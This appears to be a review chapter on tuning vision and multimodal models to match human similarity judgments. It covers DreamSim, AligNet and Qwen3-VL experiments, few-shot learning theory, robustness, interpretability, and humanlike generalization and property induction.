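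A second experiment checked that the judgments weren't specific to one task. The researchers flashed pairs of pictures for half a second each and asked whether they were identical. Models that predicted the choices well were also good at predicting which pairs people confused.

Tuning on NIGHTS also improved agreement with people about low-level distortions such as blur, but lowered it on THINGS. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that people's automatic judgments focus more on appearance than on category. Their triplets can't show that, because all three pictures in each one came from the same category, so people had little except appearance to compare. The result does show that there is no single kind of human similarity to train models on, so Goodman's point about the respect in which things are similar applies to training data too.

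### Which abilities improve

The aim of *DreamSim* was a better measure of how similar two pictures look. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* whether the same tuning makes a model more useful in general. They tuned five image models, and a combination of three of them, on NIGHTS and compared each with its original version.

| Task | Result of tuning on NIGHTS |
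|---|---|
| Counting objects | Lower error in 35 of 36 comparisons |
| Outlining objects in a picture | Better in 16 of 20 |
| Estimating depth | Better in 27 of 36 |
| Finding the same item of clothing in a shop's pictures | Better for every model |
| Classifying everyday photographs | Worse in 35 of 42 |

The clothing gains were large in relative terms. CLIP put a correct match first for 4.6% of queries before tuning and 8.6% after. The losses in classification reached 6.7 points for OpenCLIP on one dataset. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that NIGHTS helps with counting because the images in many of its triplets differ in the number of objects. They suggest that it hurts fine classification because pictures that look alike can belong to different categories, such as two species of sparrow.

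They also tuned models on 13,900 triplets from each of four sources. Triplets from NIGHTS helped most with counting and with finding clothes. Triplets of distorted image patches and triplets made from ImageNet labels made little difference, and triplets from THINGS made the models worse. This seems to contradict the gLocal results, but the tuning included no term that preserved the original neighbours, so it was closer to the naive transform. The tasks were also different, and knowing that an elephant is more like a mouse than a bus doesn't help a model count elephants.

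The amount of tuning also matters. On the clothing task, performance rose quickly at first, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above the original model's. The additional tuning had begun to erase other things the model had learned.

### AligNet: from a few human choices to a large training set

AligNet combines parts of these methods. The linear transformation is cheap but can only reweight what a network already contains, while tuning the whole network needs far more judgments than people can supply. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used a model as a stand-in for people:

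1. They fitted a linear transformation to the activations of SigLIP-So400m, a large image-text model, so that it predicted the THINGS choices. They used the same identity penalty as gLocal. This model, the teacher, agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, against a noise ceiling they put at 66.7%.
2. They ran ImageNet's training pictures through the teacher and used k-means to sort them into broad groups.
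3. They made new triplets by drawing two pictures from one group and one from another, and had the teacher judge them.
4. They tuned other image models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgments, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The teacher gave each triplet a graded answer, with a probability for each of the three choices. In the earlier example, the car was the odd one out with probability 0.71, the dog with 0.16 and the cat with 0.13. If the label recorded only "car", a student that gave the car 0.98 would have a lower loss (0.02) than one that gave it 0.71 (0.34). With the graded label, a student that answered 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.55, and one that reproduced the teacher's three probabilities has a loss of zero. The students can therefore learn which choices are close as well as which one wins. The teacher had also learned this from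 people, because the researchers fitted it to probabilities from VICE instead of to single choices.

All the student models matched people's judgments more closely on THINGS, on similarity ratings and on arrangement tasks. Some of the reported gains look very large. One model's correlation on an arrangement task grew more than 14-fold, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so it must have started below about 0.07.

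The tuning moved pictures of the same kind of thing closer together and pushed broad categories further apart. Before the tuning, an ordinary image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed lizards near other animals.

### The Levels judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, from 473 people to find out which kinds of similarity the models had been missing. Some triplets contained three broadly different things, some contained three things from one category, and some tested the boundary between categories. The table gives the range of scores across models. The last column shows how often one person's choice matched the majority of the others.

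| Triplets | Before tuning | After tuning | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Things from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Agreement with people changed most for broadly different things, where one classifier had done little better than guessing. A possible explanation from the gLocal study is that training a network to classify pictures forces it to separate tabby cats from raccoons, but doesn't require it to place them closer to each other than to a truck. Many models already agreed closely with people at category boundaries, because their training rewarded something similar. The best classifier on those triplets, ViT-L, scored 93.7% before tuning and 93.2% after, although the paper also reports a gain of 0.6% for it. These conflicting figures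 are best read as showing no change.

Some tuned models score higher than people, which is possible because the correct answer is the one most people chose, as in Linhardt and colleagues' study. When the things compared were all from the same category, the tuned models still scored lower than people, and DINO's score was 62.9% both before and after tuning.

Response times gave a separate check on the graded answers. People tend to take longer when they are unsure, so the researchers compared each triplet's response time with the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy:

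H = −Σ p log p

Here p runs over the model's three probabilities. The entropy is 1.10 if all three are equal, 0.80 if they are 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13, and 0.11 if they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. On triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between entropy and response time was at most 0.18 before tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. The students never received response times, so this is good evidence that the graded answers passed on to them some of people's uncertainty.

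Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two multimodal Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Levels. The Gemini models did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better untuned image models, but clearly worse than the tuned ones.

### Learning and robustness after AligNet

The tuned image models also learned better from little data. With one labelled picture per category, they beat their original versions in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets, which included birds, flowers and scenes. DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of pets rose 2.7-fold. Tuning also improved performance on all four BREEDS datasets (including Entity-13), where models learn a broad category from some of its subcategories and are tested on others. It raised accuracy by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

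These gains may not all come from human judgments, because the student models copied a strong image-text model that could have passed on useful knowledge. It is clearer that human judgments helped with similarity. When an AligNet model and a comparison model without the human alignment disagreed about a triplet, people's answers favoured the AligNet model, and this held for every participant in that study.

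Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't adjust to context or to differences between individuals and cultures. They also doubt that perfect agreement with human judgments would always be desirable in a technical system, because those judgments contain mistakes and contradictions. A higher agreement score may therefore not be an improvement in itself.

### Tuning multimodal models with reasons

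Image models can only learn which choice people made, but a model that produces text can also learn a reason for it. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) used the 66 dimensions from the THINGS choices to produce these reasons. For each triplet, they used Mahner and colleagues' method of removing one dimension at a time to find the one that mattered most to the human choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension. For a cat, a dog and a car, it might explain that the cat and the dog go together because both are animals.

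The researchers tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model, to write such an explanation and then choose. They mixed 80,000 of these examples with about 228,000 from ordinary picture tasks so that the models wouldn't lose their other skills. The table gives accuracy on 453,642 new triplets, for which the noise ceiling is 68.7%. It also gives the change in score on two general tests: MMMU, which has questions from many academic subjects, and MMBench, a broader test of understanding pictures.

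| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, answering at once | 41.5% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Untuned, reasoning first | 53.4% | 52.3% | 55.4% |
| Tuned | 56.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| Change on MMMU (points) | +3.1 | +3.6 | +4.3 |
| Change on MMBench (points) | −1.6 | −0.05 | −3.6 |

Tuned models score 15 to 19 points higher than untuned models that answer at once, but untuned models get most of that gain if they reason first. For the largest model, tuning added less than a point over reasoning first and lowered the MMBench score by 3.6 points. The gains on MMMU could come from the ordinary picture tasks in the training mix.

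Telling the 4-billion-parameter model in its prompt which dimension to use lowered its accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0%, so tuning did something that this prompt could not. It is less clear whether the explanations mattered, because the main results compare the tuned models with untuned models, not with the same models tuned on the choices alone. Centaur, a language model tuned on data from many psychology experiments, is a partial comparison. It scored 52.0%, but it has a different design and 70 billion parameters.

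The explanations also come from the averaged THINGS embedding rather than from people's own reasons, and each mentions only one dimension, though a real choice may depend on several. E and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes added factual errors, and that the 66 dimensions may be of little use for mathematics or geometry because they describe objects.

The researchers also compared the 4-billion-parameter model's activations with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. Tuning increased the match in all four people. The researchers' brain maps may make the improvement look more uniform than it was, because they set every decrease to almost zero before drawing the maps. They describe those decreases as tiny and due to computational noise.

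### What tuning reveals that comparing models cannot

Among untuned models, those that agree more with people's similarity judgments also tend to learn better from a few examples (see the next section). But those models differ in their data, objectives and architecture, any of which could improve both agreement and learning. Tuning changes a single network, so its original training can't explain differences between the untuned and tuned versions.

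Tuning adds extra training and new pictures as well as human judgments, so the researchers ran controls for these. In the gLocal study, they refitted the transformation after replacing each human choice in the triplets with a different one. This either left the representations unchanged or made them substantially worse for other tasks. Sundaram and colleagues also tuned SynCLR, a model that had already trained on generated pictures, and its counting and clothing results improved too. Exposure to generated pictures is therefore unlikely to explain the gains from NIGHTS. Tuning on their ImageNet triplets, which contained no human similarity judgments, had little effect.

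The controls support the claim that human judgments can improve a model, but agreement with people doesn't guarantee better learning. The OpenAI version of CLIP agrees with people on THINGS almost equally often with the naive and gLocal transforms, yet its accuracy after five examples differs by 22 points between the two. Models can also improve in some ways without agreeing more with people on THINGS. Tuning on NIGHTS made models better at counting, although the same kind of tuning lowered agreement with the THINGS choices in Fu and colleagues' tests.

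## Do models closer to human similarity judgments learn better?

Tuning an image model on human similarity judgments can help it learn better. We can't conclude from this that models that agree with people for other reasons also learn better. Here, learning better means getting more answers right, not making more humanlike errors.

### A teacher, a student and a noisy line

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist's demonstration. Both know the same materials, but they relate them so differently that the alchemist would learn little. They turn this idea into a mathematical argument.

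A representation is described by its answers to anchored triplets of the form "Is item i closer to item j than to item k?" For n items there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such questions, or 12 for four items. The misalignment between a teacher and a student is

ε = (questions they answer differently) / (all questions)

and their alignment is 1 − ε.

Suppose the teacher sees a new object and can describe it to the student only by answering triplet questions about it. With perfect alignment, the student needs on the order of d log n answers to place the object among n familiar ones in d dimensions. Otherwise, some of the teacher's answers are wrong for the student's own representation. This is like a telephone line that flips each yes or no with probability ε, and information theory gives the amount of information that each answer then carries, in bits:

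C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The student needs about 1/C times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one.

| Alignment | Information per answer (bits) | Answers needed, relative to perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

The surprising lower half of the table makes sense because a student that always disagrees with the teacher is as predictable as one that always agrees. Suppose the teacher says that an otter is closer to a seal than to a truck. A student that knows its answers are always the opposite of the teacher's can place the otter nearer the truck in its own space. It can then reverse its own answers about otters to predict the teacher's. A student that agrees half the time can't tell which of the teacher's statements to reverse,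 so it learns nothing from them.

Category labels work in the same way, since labelling a picture "cat" implies that it is more similar to other cats than to dogs. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve for few-shot learning (learning from a few labelled examples), with the best results at high and low alignment and the worst in between.

### The test with 491 image models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image models trained on ImageNet. They measured each model's alignment with people on the six image sets from Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths's study, for which about 1,200 people had given over 425,000 similarity judgments. They then kept each network fixed and trained a small classifier on its activations to recognize the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, using 1 to 80 labelled pictures per category.

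The five most aligned models learned best, whatever the number of examples. The five least aligned models also tended to do better than the five closest to the average. To test for a U shape across all the models, the researchers converted each model's alignment x to

z² = ((x − μ) / σ)²

where μ is the average alignment and σ the standard deviation. This number is large for models far from the average in either direction. It correlated positively with few-shot learning, even after they adjusted for ImageNet accuracy. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per category, which is a lot given how many other ways the models differ.

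The results match the theory less closely than the shape of the curve suggests. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement, the level expected from guessing, but the test puts it at the models' average. For a model with low alignment to learn well for the reason the theory gives, it would have to disagree with people on more than half of the triplets, which ordinary image models are unlikely to do. Even ViT-L/16, whose raw activations matched people's THINGS choices poorly, did slightly better than guessing. If the least aligned models agree with people on, say, 55% of triplets, the theory predicts that they will learn worse than models with average alignment.

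A positive correlation with z² can also arise without a U. If learning simply improved with alignment, a few models with alignment far above average could produce the correlation. The evidence for the left side of the U therefore depends mainly on the least aligned models. These include four BEiT models, transformers first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. Four models are enough to make up most of a group of five, so the left side may partly reflect one successful training method.

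Differences in training could explain why the more aligned models also learn better. Models that had trained on a larger version of ImageNet before the standard one, or had learned by copying another network's outputs, were both more aligned and better at few-shot learning. Adjusting for ImageNet accuracy doesn't remove everything a model gains from such training. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in brain data. Image models that better match people's brain activity also resemble one another more and generalize better. The paper relates these results to a property of the networks, roughly the number of directions in which activations vary around each picture. If a property like this causes both agreement with people and good learning, increasing agreement alone might not improve learning.

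One result suggests that alignment is more than a by-product of general ability. ImageNet accuracy hardly predicted how well models learned to recognize grayscale pictures of clothing from one example (r = 0.10), but z² did predict it. The relationship with z² was weaker than on CIFAR-100, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for good few-shot learning but not necessary. BEiT is evidence that it isn't necessary. The claim that it is often sufficient is harder to defend, because Muttenthaler and colleagues' naive transform made CLIP agree more with people but badly damaged its few-shot learning.

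### Sketches, odd photographs and deliberate attacks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also tested the models on pictures unlike the ones they had learned from. The table shows the average accuracy of each group of five models, chosen by how strongly their similarities correlated with people's.

| Test pictures | Most aligned | Nearest the average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that models tend to misclassify (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
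| Paintings, toys and statues (ImageNet-R) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps are large, but the table doesn't adjust for ImageNet accuracy, which correlates with scores on the three tests at 0.81 to 0.86. After the adjustment, z² correlates with those scores at only 0.15 to 0.24, so it explains about 2 to 6% of the remaining variation.

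The ImageNet-A result also differs from the theory, which predicts that robustness to adversarial examples (pictures that mislead a model but not a person) improves with alignment. The least aligned models should therefore have done worst. The researchers suggest that the U-shaped pattern appears because the test counts only right and wrong labels, which is a crude measure of how far a model and a person disagree.

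ImageNet-A contains natural photographs, but an attacker can also calculate tiny changes to a picture's pixels that make a particular model misclassify it. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) attacked 118 models this way and compared their accuracy under attack with their scores on 106 Brain-Score tests. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in that accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% for the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under the stronger ones. Some individual tests predicted robustness well, particularly those that measure whether a model relies on shape or texture.

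Robust models are not necessarily more like people, either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 classifiers that are among the most resistant to attack. The classifiers agreed with people's categorizations 61 to 73% of the time, compared with a noise ceiling of about 86 to 88%, and the more robust ones agreed no more often. Neither study measured similarity judgments, so they don't directly contradict Sucholutsky and Griffiths, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model with humanlike similarities will resist deliberate attacks.

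*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained to match recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex became more robust and behaved more like people. It also cites evidence that robust networks may not use humanlike features unless trained to.

### Models as teachers

The theory also applies when the model is the teacher and a person is the student. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested this with items arranged on grids, where an item's position stood for how the teacher or student represented it. The teacher was a program that revealed one labelled example from each category, and the student labelled the remaining items. The researchers varied alignment by rearranging the items on one of the grids.

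In simulations, each student gave an item the label of the nearest example. More alignment always helped when the teacher's error rate was fixed and not too high. There was no improvement at the low end of alignment, presumably because a student that copies the nearest label can't learn to reverse the teacher's messages. This is another reason to doubt that the left side of the U reflects learners who reverse what they are told.

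Alignment generally helped the 480 human students too. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same results as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. The researchers added the teachers' errors afterwards in their analysis, so no student learned from the wrong labels. The pattern was less clear when the categories followed the grid's columns, because many people expected a different layout.

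### Learning what people value

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether humanlike similarities help a program learn people's moral judgments from feedback. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. One group of people rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and another rated how similar the actions were to one another.

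The main agents were simple statistical programs. Each had a fixed table of similarities between actions and predicted an action's score from the scores of similar actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose one of 10 actions and received the score people had given that action, with a little noise added. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without feedback. They counted an action as bad if people had scored it below 50.

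Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent knows that stealing a quarter scores 10 and paying for coffee scores 80, and must predict the score for refusing to pay a taxi driver. If this action has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing and 0.2 to paying for coffee in the agent's table, a weighted average predicts 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24. If the similarities are reversed, perhaps because refusing to pay the driver and paying for coffee both concern payment for a service, the prediction is 66 and the agent may try it.

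Wynn and colleagues varied alignment in three ways:

- **Random errors.** They calculated a similarity table from the moral scores themselves and then corrupted it by replacing some scores with random ones. More corruption led to lower rewards and more immoral actions. This is a weak test, because the uncorrupted table already contained the answers the agent had to learn.
- **Tables from language models.** They used similarities from 20 models, whose correlations with people's similarities ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.
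- **Gradual changes.** They moved the models' tables step by step towards the human one, which improved performance for every model.

With the 20 models' tables, the benefit of alignment was clearest for new actions. More aligned agents chose actions with higher moral scores (ρ = 0.63) and chose fewer bad actions (ρ = −0.69). The results were similar for eight other values, including honesty and fairness, but not for ratings of how difficult the actions were.

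The evidence that more aligned agents take fewer harmful actions while learning is mixed. They earned higher moral scores (ρ = 0.36) but also took slightly more bad actions (ρ = 0.14). Bad actions increased with alignment for compassion, integrity and loyalty, and decreased for the other six values. Wynn and colleagues report that the extra bad actions scored just below 50 and that aligned agents took far fewer severely bad ones. That would still be a safety benefit, but a smaller one than a reduction in harmful actions overall.

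A control experiment replaced the human similarities with similarities in description length. Agents learning moral scores then took 594 bad actions, compared with 38 when they used the human similarities. But when the reward was the length of the description, the length similarities worked better during learning. Human similarities therefore help when the task depends on distinctions that people make.

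This setting is far simpler than those where people worry about harmful AI systems. The agents chose from short descriptions, received a score after every choice, and never had to plan. The scores were averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so they don't reflect disagreements about values. When nine language models played the same game, most took fewer than one bad action on average, so alignment could not have made much difference.

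An agent that earned 90 for stealing and 20 for paying for coffee could use the human table to find harmful actions just as quickly.

### Are humanlike models easier to interpret?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can understand the features that image models use. They studied six vision transformers: two ordinary classifiers, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. They used sparse autoencoders to separate each model's activations into features, such as one that responds to wheels.

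Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture, and others described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, the larger classifier scored 86 and the four newer models scored between 71 and 80. Models that were better at classifying pictures or outlining objects did not tend to have more interpretable features.

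Agreement with people on THINGS had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the clicking measure and 0.85 with both measures of the descriptions. Agreement on finer distinctions, such as those in NIGHTS, had no significant relationship with these measures. One explanation is that when a model groups things into broad categories as people do, its features correspond to categories people can name.

Six models are too few to establish this. The correlations with the broad triplets in Levels were lower (0.60 to 0.71) and not significant. Even the THINGS results are borderline, since a rank correlation across six untied models must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. Colin and colleagues also compared interpretability with many other properties, which makes it more likely that a few correlations would be high by chance.

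Interpretability correlated even more strongly with how small an area of the picture each feature responds to (0.91 for clicking and 0.99 for how well the descriptions fitted the pictures). A feature that responds only to a wheel is easier to point to than one that responds to a whole street. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this property from that of agreement with people using six models, because the two may occur together. Testing the same model before and after tuning on human similarity judgments would show whether greater agreement makes its features easier to understand.

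## Do models closer to human similarity judgments generalize as people do?

The U-shaped few-shot result and AligNet's gains in robustness are about accuracy, but generalizing as people do also means making their mistakes. Suppose people who learn that robins carry a certain parasite expect sparrows to carry it too, but doubt that penguins do. A model that generalizes as they do will make the same guesses, even if penguins turn out to carry it.

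### Why similarity might predict generalization

Shepard's law of generalization gives the most direct reason to expect a link. It holds that the tendency to extend a response from one item to another falls exponentially with the distance between them in psychological space:

g(d) = exp(−kd)

Here d is the distance and k sets how quickly the tendency falls as d grows. With k = 1, someone who has learned something about robins extends it to sparrows, at a distance of 0.2, with a strength of 0.82, and to penguins, at a distance of 1.5, with a strength of 0.22.

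Shepard derived this curve by assuming that things with the same consequence, such as being edible, occupy one region in the space. The learner knows that the first item lies in the region but not how large the region is or where it ends. Most of the regions that contain the first item also contain a nearby item, but only the large ones contain a distant item. In one dimension, a region of length s that contains the first item also contains an item at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, if s is larger than d. Averaging over the possible lengths gives a nearly exponential curve under many assumptions about how long regions tend to be.

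If a model's distances match people's and the same curve applies to both, the model should generalize as people do. But many alignment scores depend only on the order of the distances. Suppose one model puts the sparrow 0.2 from the robin, another puts it 1.2 away, and both put the penguin 1.5 from each of the other two birds. Both models pick the penguin as the odd one out. Under Shepard's law, the second model extends a fact about robins to sparrows with a strength of 0.30, not much more than the 0.22 for penguins.

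Nosofsky's work on reweighting showed that the distances that matter can also change with the task. Even a person's own similarity judgments may therefore predict only imperfectly how they sort the same items for a new purpose.

### From robins and penguins to all birds

In 1990, Daniel Osherson and colleagues applied similarity to property induction. In this task, people learn that one or more kinds of thing have an unfamiliar property and judge whether another kind has it. Their similarity-coverage model, which Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, describe in detail, gives an argument about a single kind c this strength:

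strength = α × (similarity of c to the closest premise) + (1 − α) × coverage

The premises are the kinds known to have the property. Coverage measures how well the premises represent the smallest category that contains them and the conclusion. It is the average, across members of that category, of each member's similarity to its closest premise. If the conclusion is about the whole category, the argument's strength equals the coverage.

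The table applies this to a category of four birds, with invented similarities.

| Premise | Robin | Sparrow | Owl | Penguin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins have the property | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Penguins have the property | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Robins and penguins both have it | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.88 |

The argument from robins to all birds is stronger than the one from penguins, and people also judge it to be stronger. The argument from robins and penguins together is the strongest, because every bird on the list resembles at least one of them.

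The model also predicts an error. With α = 0.5, the argument from robins to penguins has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.675 = 0.44, which is lower than the 0.68 for all birds. But if all birds have the property, penguins must have it, so the claim about penguins can't be less likely than the claim about all birds. Psychologists call this error the inclusion fallacy. An AI model that had humanlike similarities and followed this rule would commit it, unlike one that reasoned correctly.

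### Learning categories and rewards from photographs

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison for image models, in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. They gave people two learning tasks with THINGS photographs and never repeated a picture, so every choice after the first few required generalization.

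In the category task, 91 people each saw 120 pictures one at a time, decided which of two dinosaurs would want each object as a gift, and learned after each choice whether it was correct. The correct answer depended on one dimension of the human THINGS embedding, which for each person was how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the object was. The half of their pictures with the higher values went to one dinosaur and the rest to the other. In the reward task, 82 people each made 60 choices between two pictures. After each choice they saw the points for both pictures, which ranged from 0 to 100 along one of the same three dimensions. People did better than chance in both tasks and improved with practice.

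The researchers tested the activations of 86 networks, including image classifiers, self-supervised models, image-text models and language models. They fitted a simple linear model to the pictures and correct answers up to one trial, used it to predict the next, and repeated this for every trial. They then measured how well these predictions accounted for what people chose, with

McFadden's R² = 1 − (loss of the model) / (loss of a random model)

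The loss is the negative log probability of people's choices. A random model gives each option a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.69. If a model always gives its preferred option a probability of 0.7, and people choose that option 70% of the time, its loss is 0.61 and its R² is 0.12. R² can therefore look low even when a model is useful.

All but one of the networks predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task. Sixteen networks, 14 of them versions of CLIP, predicted the category choices better than the THINGS dimensions that had generated the task. Seven networks, six of them versions of CLIP, did so in the reward task. A learner with those dimensions has exactly the information it needs to find the rule, so CLIP's advantage suggests that it captured something about where people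 hesitated or went wrong. On some trials, CLIP and people made the same mistake.

Larger networks and networks trained on more images also predicted people better (ρ = 0.48 and 0.52). The table shows how fit to people's learning correlated across models with other measures of agreement with people.

| Other measure | Correlation with fit to people's learning |
|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out choices, raw activations | 0.54 |
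| THINGS odd-one-out choices, after a linear probe | 0.61 |
| Similarity ratings from Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths | 0.35 |
| Choices between pictures of the same category (NIGHTS) | no correlation |
| Parts of a picture that people find informative (ClickMe) | −0.48 |

The two highest correlations probably overstate the link, because the researchers built the learning tasks from the odd-one-out data. The hidden rules were dimensions inferred from those choices, and the photographs came from the same database. A network that clearly separates food from other things will therefore do well on both tests. Demircan and colleagues say they would expect a strong relationship for this reason, and they treat the correlations as moderate. The correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation between models unexplained, and the 0.35 from the separate ratings leaves almost 90%. The ratings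 cover other pictures and are noisy themselves, so 0.35 may understate the link.

These correlations also don't distinguish learning like people from learning well. People got most answers right, so a model that finds the rule will agree with them on most trials whether or not it makes the same mistakes. Better task performance was one of the factors correlated with a better fit.

In the ClickMe dataset, people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognize the object, and the score measures how much a network relies on the same parts. Networks with higher scores tended to predict people's learning worse. In current networks, relying on the same parts of a picture as people do may partly conflict with relating objects as people do, although other differences between the networks could also explain the negative correlation.

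### When similarity and learning come apart

Demircan and colleagues also compared networks that differed less from one another, which another group had trained on the same 15 million captioned pictures. Each was trained with one of three objectives: CLIP's, which matches pictures with captions; SimCLR's, which matches altered versions of a picture; or both together. Among networks of the same size, those trained with CLIP's objective predicted people better than those trained with SimCLR's, and those trained with both did best. But the SimCLR networks were closer to the human THINGS embedding by CKA. Across the full set of networks, closeness to that embedding had been correlated with better predictions (ρ = 0.67).

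This reversal is evidence that CKA agreement with human similarities doesn't by itself make a model generalize as people do. Other kinds of agreement may still be linked to humanlike generalization, because the learner in these tasks can reweight the activations and so use distinctions that barely affect CKA. This may also be why odd-one-out agreement after a probe predicted people's learning slightly better than raw agreement did. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because captions also carry information that altered pictures lack.

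Training networks to be more like people gave no consistent benefit. The researchers tested gLocal, DreamSim and Harmonization, which trains a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people use. On average, gLocal and Harmonization improved accuracy on the learning tasks, but they brought only some networks closer to people's choices. DreamSim made the fit to those choices worse. It was trained on judgments of pose, colour and layout, which help little in deciding whether something is food. GLocal's successes are hard to interpret because its developers fitted it to the same THINGS choices that produced the rules.

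### Training a model to learn new tasks

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, asked why people's representations suit such tasks in the first place. They propose that people constantly have to pick up new distinctions from a few examples, and that this demand shapes how they represent things. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, imposes the same demand on a network. The researchers used no human data for training, and proceeded as follows:

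1. They took the activations of four image models: SigLIP2, CLIP, DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder to break CLIP's activations into units that respond to such things as fabric items or small animals. Each of 7,251 training tasks was to tell whether a picture activates one of these units.
3. They trained a small network on sequences of 120 pictures. It had to work out from feedback which task it was facing.
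4. They kept only the network's first step, a linear transformation of the image model's activations, and compared the transformed activations with the originals.

The result has the same form as a linear probe, but no human choices were used to fit it. For all four models, it improved both the match to the THINGS choices and the prediction of people's category learning in the 2023 study's data. In the reward task, it helped DINOv3 and the masked autoencoder but made no clear difference for SigLIP2 or CLIP. The estimated probability that the transformed version better accounted for people's choices was 0.55 for SigLIP2 and 0.51 for CLIP, where 0.5 means no preference.

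SigLIP2 and CLIP therefore moved closer to people's similarity judgments but did not predict people's reward choices any better. They may have had less room to improve, since image-text models had predicted those choices best in the earlier study. In the category task, similarity and generalization improved together, but the first improvement may not have caused the second. The training tasks could have improved both, because they came from CLIP's concepts, which include animals and other categories much like the hidden rules.

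A control experiment supports the idea that learning to learn matters. A second network was trained on the same tasks but had a separate output for each, so it did not need to infer the task. Its transformed activations usually predicted people less well than the first network's, although they did about as well on reward learning for SigLIP2 and the masked autoencoder. Tasks based on textures and parts of objects also helped less than tasks based on whole concepts.

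### Extending a property to other animals

Language models can do property induction in words, so researchers can compare their judgments with people's directly. Han and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. In their first experiment, 110 people chose the stronger of two arguments about mammals, birds or vehicles. The pairs tested 11 patterns that Osherson and colleagues had described, such as people's tendency to find a conclusion about all birds better supported by a fact about robins than by one about penguins.

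GPT-4 agreed with people on several of the main patterns. Both preferred arguments in which the premise was similar to the conclusion or typical of its category, and both preferred narrower conclusions. GPT-3.5's choices often seemed to depend on which argument came first. People showed the inclusion fallacy reliably only for vehicles, so a model that avoids it for birds may still resemble these participants.

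GPT-4 and people disagreed most clearly about extra evidence that weakens an argument. If flies have some property, bees may well have it. Many people become less confident about bees when they learn that orangutans have it too, because the property no longer seems special to insects. The similarity-coverage model predicts this, since the category the premises must cover grows from insects to animals. GPT-4 favoured the argument with the extra premise in all three domains, and in its explanations it often assumed that more examples must make a conclusion stronger. People may also assume that whoever chose the examples meant them to be informative, and GPT-4 may not have taken this into account.

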